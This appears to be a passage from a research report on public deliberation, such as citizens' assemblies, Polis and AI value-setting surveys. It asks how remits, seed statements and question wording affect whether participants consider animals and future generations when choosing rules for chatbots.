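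Some evidence suggests that groups can consider people who are not present. Kulha and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on immigration in which participants became more willing to consider immigrants' views, even in groups without immigrants. Supporters of immigration seemed to speak on their behalf. But another analysis of the same experiment found that having an immigrant in the group helped make attitudes more favourable. Animals and future people cannot join the group, so they can benefit only from the first effect, and only if someone in the group is willing to speak for them. Participants in the experiment also knew from the start whose interests were at issue.

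A larger experiment, reported in *Paying for the future* (MacKenzie and Caluwaerts, 2021), tested whether deliberation affects support for climate action. According to Kulha and colleagues' summary, deliberation made participants more supportive of climate policies and more willing to make sacrifices such as paying higher gas taxes. This matters for future generations, who will live with more of the warming. But people can support a gas tax for their own sake or their children's, and a discussion of climate policy already directs attention to long-term harm. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the same people would think of future generations while discussing how polite a chatbot should be.

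### The jury on a rainforest road

An Australian jury's views on an environmental question changed much more. In 2000, 12 citizens spent four days considering what to do with the Bloomfield Track, a rough road in the country's tropical far north-east, in an area now recognised for its World Heritage significance. They could recommend surfacing it with bitumen, covering it with gravel, stabilising its steep slopes, leaving it alone or closing it. According to *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007), the number of jurors who ranked closure first rose from two to seven by the end, and the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero.

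Other measurements, however, suggest that the jurors had not come to care more about the rainforest. The researchers asked them to sort 42 statements by how strongly they agreed with each, and identified four outlooks from the patterns. One of these, "Preservation", combined strong support for conservation with opposition to development in the region. Eleven of the 12 jurors shared this outlook to a significant degree beforehand, and 11 did afterwards. The average strength of their agreement was the same. Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that the jurors' basic commitments to the environment and the local community had not changed substantially.

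The participants' beliefs about the road changed a great deal. When they rated the statements freely before deliberating, they all agreed that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the road mattered for access to remote areas. Afterwards, they all disagreed with both claims. They took account of an existing inland route and worried more that the road would open the rainforest to housing and commerce. Deliberation therefore made them less concerned about the reefs, though more likely to favour closing the road.

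In *Deliberation in the wilderness*, Niemeyer (2004) argues that political interests had used symbolic claims to divide people who largely agreed about the environment, and that the jury helped its members set those claims aside and form their own judgements. If this is right, deliberation allowed the jurors to act on a concern they already had. Something similar might happen with animals, since people who dislike cruelty often know little about how animals are treated on farms and in laboratories. But the group would have to be discussing farms or laboratories, as the jury was discussing the rainforest.

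Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. This supports Garner's emphasis on information. However, Goodin and Niemeyer say that the information phase involved a large amount of internal deliberation, so the finding may also support Goodin's view that people do much of their reconsidering in their own heads. A before-and-after study of a single jury of 12 people over four days cannot show how much information and internal deliberation each contributed, or rule out other influences.

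Information does not always change opinions, either. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a study connected with a citizens' jury on forests in Lapland. People who read the jury's full statement learned more about the issue but did not change their attitudes. A news story about the jury generally did not increase readers' knowledge, and it reinforced some false beliefs. These participants were readers, not jurors, and a written statement may affect people less than witnesses or video would. Still, organisers should not assume that a paragraph on animal welfare in a briefing pack will affect participants as undercover footage did in the British workshops.

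### When the subject is a chatbot

All of these studies began with a question about animals, the environment or the future. An organiser of a deliberation on chatbots would need to know how often people mention animals when given an unrelated subject, but none of the studies measured this. The available evidence gives little reason to expect that they would do so often. Information about animals can shift opinions, but a briefing on chatbots is unlikely to include any unless the organiser adds it. A general increase in concern for animals might carry over from one subject to another, but none of the studies found such an increase.

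Inviting participants by lottery may do little to bring in people who care about animals. Moseley and Herman (2026), in *Assessing the potential of citizens’ deliberative forums to revitalise political engagement*, note that the people who accept an invitation to a mini-public may already care more about its subject. A climate assembly may therefore attract people who worry about the environment, while an assembly on chatbots would be more likely to attract people with opinions about technology, who may have no particular interest in animals.

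Suppose that one person in fifty would mention animals unprompted. An assembly of 100 people would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such person, but a table of eight only about 15 per cent. People at most tables would never hear the point unless a facilitator passed it on or someone raised it in a full session. A small jury might easily finish without anyone mentioning animals.

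One person may also have trouble persuading the others. The few Welfare Quality jurors who were sympathetic to animal rights failed to persuade the rest, even though the exercise was about animals. A more modest proposal, such as having the chatbot mention animal welfare when a farmer asks how to house hens, would probably meet less resistance because it does not require anyone to give up meat. The group would still need to know how housing affects hens, and an expert on language models may not be able to tell them.

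Deliberation is more likely to widen concern for future generations than for animals. Participants are likely to think of their children or grandchildren, and discussion may make them somewhat more willing to plan for people who come later. The Finnish results suggest a small shift in general attitudes, and perhaps none when protecting future people means giving something up now. A group discussing chatbots might agree that AI should be good for humanity in the long run without considering what today's users would have to give up.

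An organiser could test these expectations cheaply. Participants could list everyone and everything that a chatbot's answers might affect, without being given examples, before the briefing, after the discussion and again a few months later. A randomly chosen comparison group would read the same briefing and write lists at the same times, without taking part in a discussion. If animals or future people appeared more often in the discussion group's lists than in the comparison group's, and the difference lasted, the organiser would have evidence that discussion itself had widened participants' concern.

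## Setting the remit: what climate and biodiversity assemblies did

When someone at an assembly mentions hens, or people living in 2150, the facilitator must either pursue the point or lead the group back to its assigned question. The remit is the main guide to which the facilitator should do. Exercises on AI provide little evidence of how this choice affects animals and future generations, so the best comparison is with assemblies on climate and biodiversity, whose members had months to think about nature and the future.

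### How Ireland's assembly came to discuss rights for nature

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up the Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss in February 2022. The assembly's *Terms of Reference* asked members how the state could improve its response to biodiversity loss. The document listed topics to consider, such as the causes of the loss, the views of the public and interest groups, and the fit with policy on farming, tourism and economic development. It did not mention future generations, the constitution or legal rights for nature.

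The terms did leave room for these subjects, because the list of topics was not exhaustive and the assembly could agree its own work programme. The government could reject any recommendation, but it had to respond to each one and give a timetable for those it accepted.

The Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss had 99 members of the public and a chair, Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, whom the prime minister appointed. The organisers invited 20,000 households, received 2,130 valid applications and drew members by stratified lottery. Between May 2022 and January 2023, the members heard 87 speakers and spent more than 21 hours in small-group discussion. They agreed 159 recommendations, 73 by consensus and 86 by ballot.

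The assembly's final report says that the organisers added a talk on environmental rights in October 2022 in response to members' questions and some of the 647 written submissions. The speaker, law professor Áine Ryall, explained that some countries treat nature as a legal entity with enforceable rights, much as the law treats a company, so someone can go to court on nature's behalf.

Rights for nature got a session of its own because members were interested in it, but speakers and campaigners had helped create that interest. At the members' first meeting, a scientist asked whether humans have the right to destroy nature, and in September a council heritage officer asked whether nature has an intrinsic right to survive. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a website that follows rights-of-nature initiatives, reports that lawyers from Ireland and the UK sent the assembly a proposal for a referendum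 that month. According to the farming news site Agriland, the Irish Wildlife Trust also argued for letting nature assert its rights in court.

The assembly recommended a referendum on amending the constitution to protect biodiversity, and voted separately on what the amendment should contain.

| Proposal | Support | Do not support | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a referendum to protect biodiversity | 83% | 17% | 0% |
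| Human rights to a healthy environment and stable climate, including rights for future generations | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| Human rights to environmental information, participation and justice | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| Rights for nature to exist, flourish and be restored | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| Rights for nature to be a party in lawsuits and official decisions | 78% | 4% | 18% |

A referendum to protect biodiversity was supported by 83 per cent of members, a figure Eco Jurisprudence Monitor wrongly gives as support for a referendum on rights of nature. The two proposals about nature's rights received 74 and 78 per cent. Most of the members who gave no response on the details were probably among the 17 per cent who opposed any referendum. If so, about nine in ten of those who wanted a referendum also wanted nature to have a right to exist and flourish.

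The vote is weaker evidence of support for the rights of future generations. Those rights appeared as one example within a proposal about human rights to a healthy environment, so members could have supported it for the sake of people alive today. A separate ballot line on future generations would have removed the ambiguity.

The members' reasons for protecting nature were also mixed. Their report says that biodiversity has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its usefulness. But it introduces the constitutional recommendation by saying that nature needs enough protection to keep supplying people with food, clean water and air. Someone could accept the second reason and still see no need to protect a species that does nothing for humans.

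### Species, ecosystems and individual animals

The Irish remit put species and ecosystems up for discussion but did much less for individual animals. None of the recommendations put to a ballot mentions animal welfare. One calls for regularly reviewing the list of species that people may hunt, to keep it consistent with the list of endangered species. This would protect animals of rare species but do nothing for common animals that suffer just as much when shot.

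In one case the interests of nature and of individual animals probably conflicted. Members voted by 95 to 4 per cent for effective population controls on invasive animals such as non-native deer and mink. The recommendation does not specify a method, but controlling such animals commonly involves killing them. There are good ecological reasons for this, since deer eat young trees and mink prey on ground-nesting birds. But a deer has an interest in staying alive whether or not its species is native to Ireland, and nothing in the remit prompted members to weigh that interest.

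The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly on biodiversity loss calls for switch to more plant-based diet* (2023) reports that the assembly voted by 60 to 39 per cent to recommend encouraging people to eat a more plant-based diet. Of all the recommendations put to the vote, this one could spare the most farm animals, but it had the least support, while most of the others had above 90 per cent. The assembly placed the proposal under farming and biodiversity, so the vote does not measure how much members cared about the animals. A remit on biodiversity could equally have led the assembly to advise replacing beef with chicken, which needs less land for the same amount of meat but involves killing many more animals.

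An organiser who wants participants to consider animals therefore cannot rely on words such as "nature" or "the environment". The remit has to mention animals or be about them, like the remit of an assembly convened by the RSPCA, a British animal charity.

### Who brought up future generations

The Irish assembly heard about future generations mainly from its speakers. At the September meeting, the philosopher Roman Krznaric gave a talk called "How to be a Good Ancestor" and led members in an exercise about the legacy they wanted to leave. The chair later wrote in her foreword that people could "be good ancestors" by valuing their natural heritage as much as their cultural heritage. The assembly's first recommendation is that the state protect biodiversity for future generations, and another is that electoral cycles must not constrain biodiversity plans.

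Members might have reached similar conclusions without the talk. *Citizens' Assemblies and the European Green Deal* (Horvat, Momčilović and colleagues, 2025), a study published by a foundation linked to Europe's Green parties, argues that assembly members can plan for the long term more easily than politicians because they do not face re-election. But not facing re-election does not in itself give members a reason to think about future people.

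The assembly also agreed not to examine climate change in detail, because an earlier Irish assembly had already done so. This saved time, but the head of Ireland's environmental protection agency told members that climate change was set to become the main cause of biodiversity loss by the end of the century. The assembly therefore left out much of a problem that will matter more to people living in 2100 than to its members.

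The minister for nature, Malcolm Noonan, set up a parallel children's assembly of 35 randomly selected members aged 7 to 17, who met over two weekends in 2022. According to the Government of Ireland's *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* (2024), they produced 58 "calls to action". Six of the children presented their work to the adults in November, before the adults settled their recommendations. The adults asked the state to take the children's proposals into account.

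Marc Ó Cathasaigh, then a Green Party member of parliament, told the Dáil, its lower house, that the children had also asked legislators to put the rights of nature at the heart of their decisions. In that speech, *Dáil Statement on Biodiversity Action*, he added that today's children will live with the consequences. This is a good reason to hear from them, but their interests may differ from those of people born after 2100. A seven-year-old in 2022 will be 85 at the end of the century, and so has as little personal reason as most adults to object to a policy that postpones a burden until 2150.

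The parliamentary Joint Committee on Environment and Climate Action met six of the young members in November 2023. Its *Report on the examination of recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly report* (2023) records the view that biodiversity loss needs action for the benefit of future generations. It also notes that children should not carry the responsibility alone, and that adults with power must act. An organiser who adds a youth panel should likewise still ask the adults about future people.

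### What the state did next

The committee examined the proposed referendum and heard evidence on how rights of nature had worked abroad. Ecuador put them in its constitution in 2008, and one witness said officials there had changed mining permits to protect fragile ecosystems. Some members worried that voters given separate questions on human environmental rights and rights of nature might approve only the first. Mary Dobbs, a lawyer who had advised the assembly, warned that a single question might leave the country with neither.

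In December 2023, the committee asked the government to start preparing for a referendum within the life of the current Dáil. Its announcement refers to "the rights of nature and/or the right to a healthy environment" (Oireachtas, 2023). The assembly had asked for both, but the "and/or" wording meant the government could satisfy the committee by giving people a right to a healthy environment without giving nature any rights.

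The government's commitments were cautious. Under a new national biodiversity plan, the parks and wildlife service would explore ways of formally recognising rights of nature, according to a parliamentary record from February 2024 (Oireachtas, 2024). In March, the environment minister supported constitutional rights for nature in principle but said the wording needed further assessment (Oireachtas, 2024). The Dáil dissolved that November without having put the question to voters.

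Just before the dissolution, the Government of Ireland announced that over 90 per cent of the two assemblies' proposals were "implemented or in progress". It counted a proposal if existing policies incorporated elements of it, a low standard that a promise to explore rights of nature could meet without anyone drafting an amendment. Quill's *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* notes that the role of such assemblies in constitutional change remains unclear.

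More practical measures have followed. The Irish Times' *Nature restoration plan seeks to reverse biodiversity decline in the State* (2026) describes a national plan, published in November 2026, that includes returning 300 kilometres of rivers to their original course by 2050. The assembly had urged Ireland to support the EU's nature restoration law, but every member state must produce such a plan, so the assembly cannot take all the credit. Ryan (2026), who was environment minister when the assembly reported, objects in *The €1 billion battle to restore Ireland’s nature* that the plan has no funding in place.

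### France, the UK and the Global Assembly

Three other assemblies received quite different questions. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020 at the government's request. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members in 2020 and reported to six committees of the House of Commons. The Global Assembly met online in 2021 with a core group of 100 people from around the world and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit.

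| Assembly | Question in brief | Absent parties in the question | Related result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | How can the state improve its response to biodiversity loss? | Nature, as the subject | Proposed constitutional rights for nature and for future generations |
| France | How can France cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice? | None | Proposed a constitutional duty to preserve biodiversity and a crime of ecocide, or severe damage to ecosystems |
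| UK | How should the UK meet its target of net zero emissions by 2050? | None | Made protecting and restoring the natural world a guiding principle |
| Global | How can humanity address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way? | Nature, through the word "ecological" | Called for laws against ecocide |

None of the four questions mentions future generations or individual animals. But an assembly can still help absent parties that its remit doesn't mention if its subject affects them. Climate policy affects future people, for example, so members can protect them by recommending rapid emissions cuts, even if they never say "future generations".

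The French case is the clearest example of members going beyond their question. The government had asked for ways to reduce emissions, but members proposed a constitutional duty to preserve biodiversity, which would not directly reduce them. Members decided that lasting climate policy needed stronger legal foundations. The amendment failed in 2021 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on its wording. A new environmental law did use the word "ecocide", but only for a lesser offence than the one members had proposed.

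The Global Assembly's question was the most open. It called for a fair response without specifying fair to whom, so members could consider fairness to poor countries, future generations or other species.

### The dispute over the 2050 target

The committees asked Climate Assembly UK how to meet the 2050 net zero target, which Parliament had written into law in 2019. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that had campaigned for a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025 and objected that the most important decision was already made.

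The date matters a great deal to people born later. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so warming depends largely on total emissions. If a country's emissions fall in a straight line from their 2020 level to zero in 2025, it will emit as much in total as in two and a half years at the 2020 rate. If they reach zero in 2050 instead, it will emit six times as much, equivalent to 15 years at the 2020 rate.

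The committees still had a reasonable case for fixing the date. Members had only six weekends to consider travel, heating, food, electricity and other subjects, and politicians were more likely to use advice that fitted existing law. Members could also still influence total emissions by recommending that the largest cuts come early. Extinction Rebellion's preferred date of 2025 would also have restricted members' conclusions, because an assembly told to reach net zero by then could not have decided that the burden on people alive now was too great.

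An organiser can avoid part of this problem by treating an official target as a starting point. The French question asked for a cut of "at least" 40 per cent, so members could recommend a larger cut but not a smaller one. The UK committees could have kept 2050 as the planning assumption and held a separate vote on whether that date was too late, about right or too early. The politicians would still have received practical advice, and would also have learned whether members accepted the target.

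The remit for an AI exercise can fix the answer in the same way, even if it contains no number. If a company asks how its chatbot can best serve users, it has already decided whose interests come first. Participants can discuss accuracy, privacy and tone, but a rule that benefits hens by making the chatbot slightly less useful to a farmer would be a wrong answer to the question.

### What an AI exercise can borrow

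Because of the Irish assembly's subject, any member who talked about rivers or birds was on topic, and the organisers had good reason to invite ecologists. An exercise on chatbot rules has no such built-in link to nature. Someone who mentions birds must first explain why they are relevant, and a facilitator who is short of time may reasonably move on.

Some features of the Irish remit would work just as well for AI. An organiser can let members add a session, as the Irish members in effect did with environmental rights, and can allow time for it. The Irish members also voted for an extra meeting when they needed more time to discuss their recommendations. The organiser can also require the developer to answer every recommendation, which would at least stop it quietly ignoring one about animals. Online voting lacks most of this flexibility. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could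 add statements, but they could not call a witness or ask for another day.

Part of the subject could also go to a body that already deals with nature. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, describes five models for public deliberation on AI, one of which is an expert group that commissions work from existing assemblies. Such a group could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects. Its members would already know something about energy and water and wouldn't need persuading that the environment was relevant.

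But dividing the work this way could leave gaps. A climate assembly would probably examine the electricity and water that data centres use, while a separate panel on chatbots would consider what the models say. A chatbot's advice to a farmer on housing hens might fall outside both remits, because it has little to do with data centres and the chatbot panel may consider only users. Organisers would need to specify in each remit which body is responsible for the effects of a model's advice on animals and future people.

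### Three remits for the same chatbot

If a developer consulted the public with an invitation like the one used for Collective Constitutional AI, small changes to its wording would affect participants' opportunities to mention animals and future people.

The remit "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot" does not specify whose interests count. Participants may propose that the chatbot mention animal welfare when a farmer asks about henhouses, or that it consider people centuries from now when a ministry asks about nuclear waste. Both are rules for a chatbot, so a moderator should accept them. But participants have to think of animals and future generations themselves. If nobody does, the developer should not report this as a lack of public support for considering them.

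A remit can ask openly who should count: "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot. Whose interests, if anyone's beyond the user's, should it consider?" Any answer is now on topic, including animals, future people, the user's family, workers in other countries and nobody else. Without the words "if anyone's", the question would assume that somebody besides the user should count. This version does not favour animals over other groups that the developer may have overlooked. Some participants will still list only humans out of habit, so the absence of animals from the answers would be better evidence of indifference than under the silent remit, but far from proof.

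A remit could name animals and future people directly: "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot. Should it consider the interests of animals? Should it consider the interests of people not yet born? If so, how?" This wording lets participants discuss difficult cases, such as whether the chatbot should raise animal welfare with a farmer who asked only about costs. They can also answer no, which gives the developer a clear refusal on record instead of an ambiguous silence. The two questions are separate because someone may care about future people but not about animals. But participants may take the naming as a hint about what the developer wants, or give these groups more attention than others the remit leaves out.

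Slightly rewording the third version to ask "How should our chatbot protect animals and future people?" would repeat the problem with the 2050 target. Participants could choose the means but could not say that the chatbot should leave the matter to its users. Supporters of animal protection might welcome the resulting rules, but a critic could fairly point out that nobody had the chance to vote against the goal.

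For a first exercise, the open version is usually the best remit. It puts animals and future people within scope without making them the announced theme, and the organiser can still ask all participants about them by name later. The naming version suits a developer that has already decided to write a rule on animals or future generations and wants to know what it should contain, as long as participants can also advise against having such a rule.

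## Writing the questions, prompts and seed statements

A remit that allows discussion of animals and future generations does little for them if participants spend an hour on statements about tone and privacy. In most online exercises, people react to short statements, ready-made answers or survey questions. The organiser writes many of these, and the platform's rules determine whether anyone else sees a participant's own idea.

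### How a statement reaches voters on Polis

Before a Polis exercise on chatbot rules begins, the organiser writes an opening question and usually some seed statements. Participants can then add their own statements, such as "The AI should consider animal suffering." In their paper *Polis*, the platform's developers (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) recommend a broad opening question such as "What problems are you facing?" and advise against leading ones such as "Should we ban all guns?" "Should AI protect animals?" would also be leading, because participants could write little except versions of yes and no.

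Most participants never write anything. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, reports roughly ten voters for every person who submits a statement. At that ratio, a conversation with 1,000 participants would have about 100 writers. If one writer in fifty thought of animals, only about two people would mention them.

A moderator then decides whether to keep the statement. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, participants submitted nearly 200 statements and moderators kept 98, removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues admit that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on moderators to try to avoid it. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues also excluded statements about what the product could do, as opposed to the values it should follow. That rule would probably exclude "The AI should be able to spot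 a sick hen in a photo" but not "The AI should care about sick hens", though both writers may want the same thing.

Polis shows the surviving statements one at a time. It picks the next one at random, but gives some statements a better chance than others. Small and colleagues calculate each statement's weight as follows:

Weight = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, and P is the estimated share who pass. E is higher for statements that help separate the opinion groups. N is the number of votes so far. The last factor, which helps new statements get noticed, starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes and is close to 1 after 30.

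Polis would therefore be more likely to show the statement about animal suffering at first. If E were equal, a statement with no votes would be about eleven times as likely to appear next as one with 30 votes, with 70 per cent agreeing and 10 per cent passing. But suppose that after 30 votes, 40 per cent of voters had agreed with the animal statement and 40 per cent had passed, perhaps because they could not see what animals had to do with a chatbot. It would then be only about a sixth as likely to appear as the popular statement. Fewer people would see it, but it would not disappear. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* explains that Polis may still show any approved statement to any participant.

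When many people pass on a statement, the reason may be poor wording more than lack of interest. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passing as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but notes a debate about whether technical language also leads people to pass on experts' statements. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of notes by an experienced facilitator, adds that people may pass because they reject a statement's premise or find its language too strong. Many people would probably pass on "The AI should recognise decapod sentience" but vote on "The AI should take seriously that crabs and lobsters may feel pain."

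Even statements that circulate well get few votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, each of the 275 statements received about 139 votes on average, or about 70 from each of the two opinion groups if they voted in equal numbers. In a sample that small, a statement that 85 per cent of a group supports could easily record anywhere from 77 to 93 per cent agreement. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in both groups would have been very close to the cut-off for the constitution, so chance could have decided whether it was included.

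### Whether the seeds changed the constitution

Huang and colleagues think their 21 seed statements probably made no material difference, and the number of statements added later partly supports this. A participant who arrived near the end and voted on 38 statements drawn at random from the pool of 275 would have seen only about three seeds.

People who arrived early saw many more seed statements. Participants had to vote before they could write, so the first participant had to vote on all 21 seeds. Moderators kept about one new statement for every four participants. If that rate had been steady, the seeds would have made up at least half the pool until about the 80th participant. The true cutoff was probably earlier, because early statements were less likely to repeat existing ones. Still, the seeds may have been prominent for dozens of people.

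The early writers' statements then became examples for later participants. Small and colleagues say that participants are more likely to see and vote on statements submitted early, even though Polis gives new ones extra weight. A late participant might never see the seed on free speech but might see several statements it had inspired.

Participants' confusion in the pilots without seeds also counts against at least the strongest form of the claim. If the seeds helped later participants write suitable statements, they changed what people wrote. They may have affected only the form of the statements and people's sense of what was in scope, leaving them free to choose their own subjects. This was possible, since some participants asked for accessibility for disabled people without a seed on the subject. But someone who wonders whether animals belong in an exercise about chatbots may write about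 them only if they seem to be in scope.

*Facilitating a Polis Conversation* compares seed statements to chalk lines on a sports pitch, because they show people what they have permission to say. It recommends leaving gaps for participants to fill, and notes that people who submit one statement tend to submit more. This advice is reasonable when participants can see the gaps. Someone who reads seed statements on racism, free speech and democracy may well notice that religion is missing, but is much less likely to notice the absence of animals such as hens.

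Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen another set of seeds. An organiser could test how much the choice matters by randomly dividing 1,000 participants among ten Polis conversations of 100 people. Five would start with seeds that include animals and future people, and five with the same number of seeds on other subjects. The organiser would compare how many new statements on animals and future people participants wrote in each. The conversations must be separate because participants read one another's statements, so the seeds in a single conversation would influence every group in it.

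### Prompts with ready-made answers

In OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec, participants ranked ready-made answers and could not introduce new subjects. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal reply. On average, participants' rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying the company's rules, but this figure does not measure whether people would agree with the company on subjects the prompts left out.

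For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI developed its prompts from realistic user scenarios that covered 12 principles in the Model Spec, such as being fair, showing empathy, expressing uncertainty and not overstepping. None of the 12 mentions animals, nature or future people. Starting from existing rules is well suited to finding out whether people dislike one of them, but not to discovering that a rule is missing.

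The question "How many hens can I keep in a 200-square-metre barn?" could have come under the principle on overstepping, since people may disagree about whether a chatbot should raise animal welfare when nobody has asked. But someone looking for contested subjects could easily overlook it because it reads like a request for a number.

The answers participants choose from matter as much as the prompt. A language model wrote OpenAI's candidate answers to represent different opinions about the best reply. If all four answers about the barn gave only a number, participants could not favour one that mentioned the hens. An organiser would need at least one answer that raised the hens' welfare and another of similar length and quality that did not. Otherwise, a preference for the more thorough answer could look like concern for hens.

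When a prompt involves someone other than the user, that person tends to appear in the criteria for a good answer. In one of the published examples, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, and the criteria include challenging sexist stereotypes. In another, a user wants to adopt a child with forged papers, and one criterion is to explain the harm to the child. The published lists combine participants' criteria with those the researchers supplied, so we can't tell which group thought of the child. But a prompt about adoption makes it easy to think of the child, and a prompt about a barn might also make it easy to think of the hens inside.

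For each prompt, participants in the OpenAI survey rated six criteria that the researchers had supplied, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could then write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each had only its author's rating.

A criterion written by one participant could still affect the results. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score models' answers, multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A supplied criterion that 16 people rated at +5 on average would count for 5 × 2 = 10. If one participant wrote "mention the hens' welfare" and rated it +10, that criterion would also count for 10 × 1 = 10. The score would reflect one person's strong opinion, but nobody would know whether the other participants supported it, opposed it or had not thought of it. A second round in which participants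 rated a sample of one another's criteria would solve this.

The published dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, so researchers can check how often animals and future generations appear in it. A search for words such as "animal" or "future generations" would find the obvious cases. Researchers could also read prompts about food, farming, pest control, public debt or waste, where animals or future people may have something at stake even if the user does not mention them. The criteria participants wrote for those prompts would be better evidence of their spontaneous concern than the number of prompts on the subject, because OpenAI chose the prompts.

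### A survey that named animals

In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people directly about animals, in partnership with the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that develops AI to interpret animal communication. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* reports the views of 1,057 people in 67 countries, who answered survey questions, wrote replies to open-ended questions and voted on one another's replies.

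This was the fifth round of the Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large text discussions. Organisers can also use Remesh to inform people before asking for their views. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which participants learned about an issue before they discussed it.

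Respondents were very willing to talk about animals. In the Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, 60 per cent thought that animals should take part in human democracy in some capacity. But apparent support varied greatly from question to question, as the table shows (questions are paraphrased).

| Question | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
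| Should animals take part in human democracy? | 60% said yes, in some capacity | Whether they meant voting, advising or having a human proxy |
| If AI gave us better insight into animals' needs, should an animal have the right to a representative, such as a lawyer? | 42.6% said yes | What they would think without such AI |
| Which approach to protecting animals do you prefer? | 63.2% chose relationships and communication, 25.0% shared decision-making and 11.8% legal rights and representation | Whether they would also accept the approaches they did not choose |
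| How appealing is a society governed by AI that uses data from humans and from nature? | 59.2% said somewhat appealing and 20.0% very appealing | What they would give up for it |

The 60 per cent figure combines very different proposals, from the modest step of letting a human speak for elephants at a planning inquiry to the radical one of giving elephants a vote. The Earth Species Project's summary does not give separate figures for voting, advice and proxies, so a government could not tell from it which proposals people would accept.

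When respondents had to choose one of three approaches, only 11.8 per cent preferred legal rights and representation, although 42.6 per cent had supported a right to a lawyer or similar representative in a separate question. These results are compatible, because someone who wanted both good relationships with animals and legal protection for them could choose only one. The question about a lawyer also asked people to imagine that AI had improved our understanding of animals, which may have made the idea seem more practical.

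The wording of the options may also have contributed to the gap. Building relationships sounds pleasant and requires nothing definite of anyone, so a farmer and a vegan could both choose it while disagreeing about whether to eat animals. One option for protecting animals gave them "legal status as a recognized creature with a voice" and compared their rights to those of a minor child. This was probably the legal option in the three-way question. If so, some people who want stricter cruelty laws may have rejected it because they did not want animals to have rights like a child's.

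Most people put relationships first when they could pick only one approach. That is a safer conclusion than the Collective Intelligence Project's, which is that the public "overwhelmingly" prefers relationships to legal rights. An organiser who wants to know which protections people would accept should ask about each one separately, and could then ask people to rank those they support.

The Earth Species Project had a stake in the answers because it builds the technology the survey was about. In its summary, it calls decoding animal communication inevitable and describes the results as "a clear mandate from the global public" to build such tools with humility. The figures only partly support that claim. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 45.2 per cent of respondents thought understanding animals was a good use of AI, 11 times as many as rejected the idea, and about half did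 neither.

Partners influence the Global Dialogues openly. The Collective Intelligence Project says that it includes questions from organisations that use the dialogues "in pursuit of their own agendas", so readers can take the partner's interests into account. Both organisations also published results that could be awkward for developers. Nearly 85 per cent of respondents wanted strict rules on how companies that profit from animals use AI to understand them, and many worried that people would use it to exploit animals. But even a partner that is open about its role can influence a survey by helping to choose its subject. People who had just spent a session imagining conversations with whales may have been more sympathetic to animals than they would be when asking a chatbot for a chicken recipe.

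Summaries can also change the message. On its page for downloading the full *Global Dialogues* report, the Collective Intelligence Project states that over 90 per cent believe animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. The Earth Species Project gives separate figures of 94 per cent for emotion, 91 per cent for language and only 63 per cent for culture. Organisers should publish the exact questions beside the results so that readers can catch such differences.

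### How wording changes the answer

In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, Small and colleagues report that opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but agreed that fair regulation and insurance were important. These statements differed in meaning as well as wording, so the comparison is not a controlled test of wording, but it suggests that people who feel accused may reject a statement even when they would support the reform behind it. Farmers would probably vote against "Farmers are cruel to hens", but many might agree with "Hens on farms could have better lives."

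Survey researchers have found similar effects when the meaning barely changes. In a classic example, more people say a government should "not allow" something than say it should "forbid" it, though the result would be the same. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which researchers call acquiescence. A platform whose seeds all favour protecting animals could therefore record more support than exists. *Seed Comments*, part of Polis' documentation, recommends submitting seeds on both sides of an issue.

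When a statement combines several ideas, agreement with it doesn't show which of them people accept. One reply in the Global Dialogue read, "Since animals can speak, they have inherent rights and should be protected." The Collective Intelligence Project reports at least 62 per cent agreement with it among people who favoured legal status for animals. Someone who agreed may have thought animals should be protected whether or not they can speak. In an exercise on chatbot rules, a statement such as "The AI should protect animals and future generations" would have the same fault.

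People also tend to agree with general statements because these leave out the difficult part. Huang and colleagues warn that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how a model should apply it. Nearly everyone might want a chatbot to avoid harming animals, but they could disagree about whether it should help someone poison rats. Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises show participants examples of a model's behaviour, which would reveal such disagreements.

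### Six seeds on animals and future people

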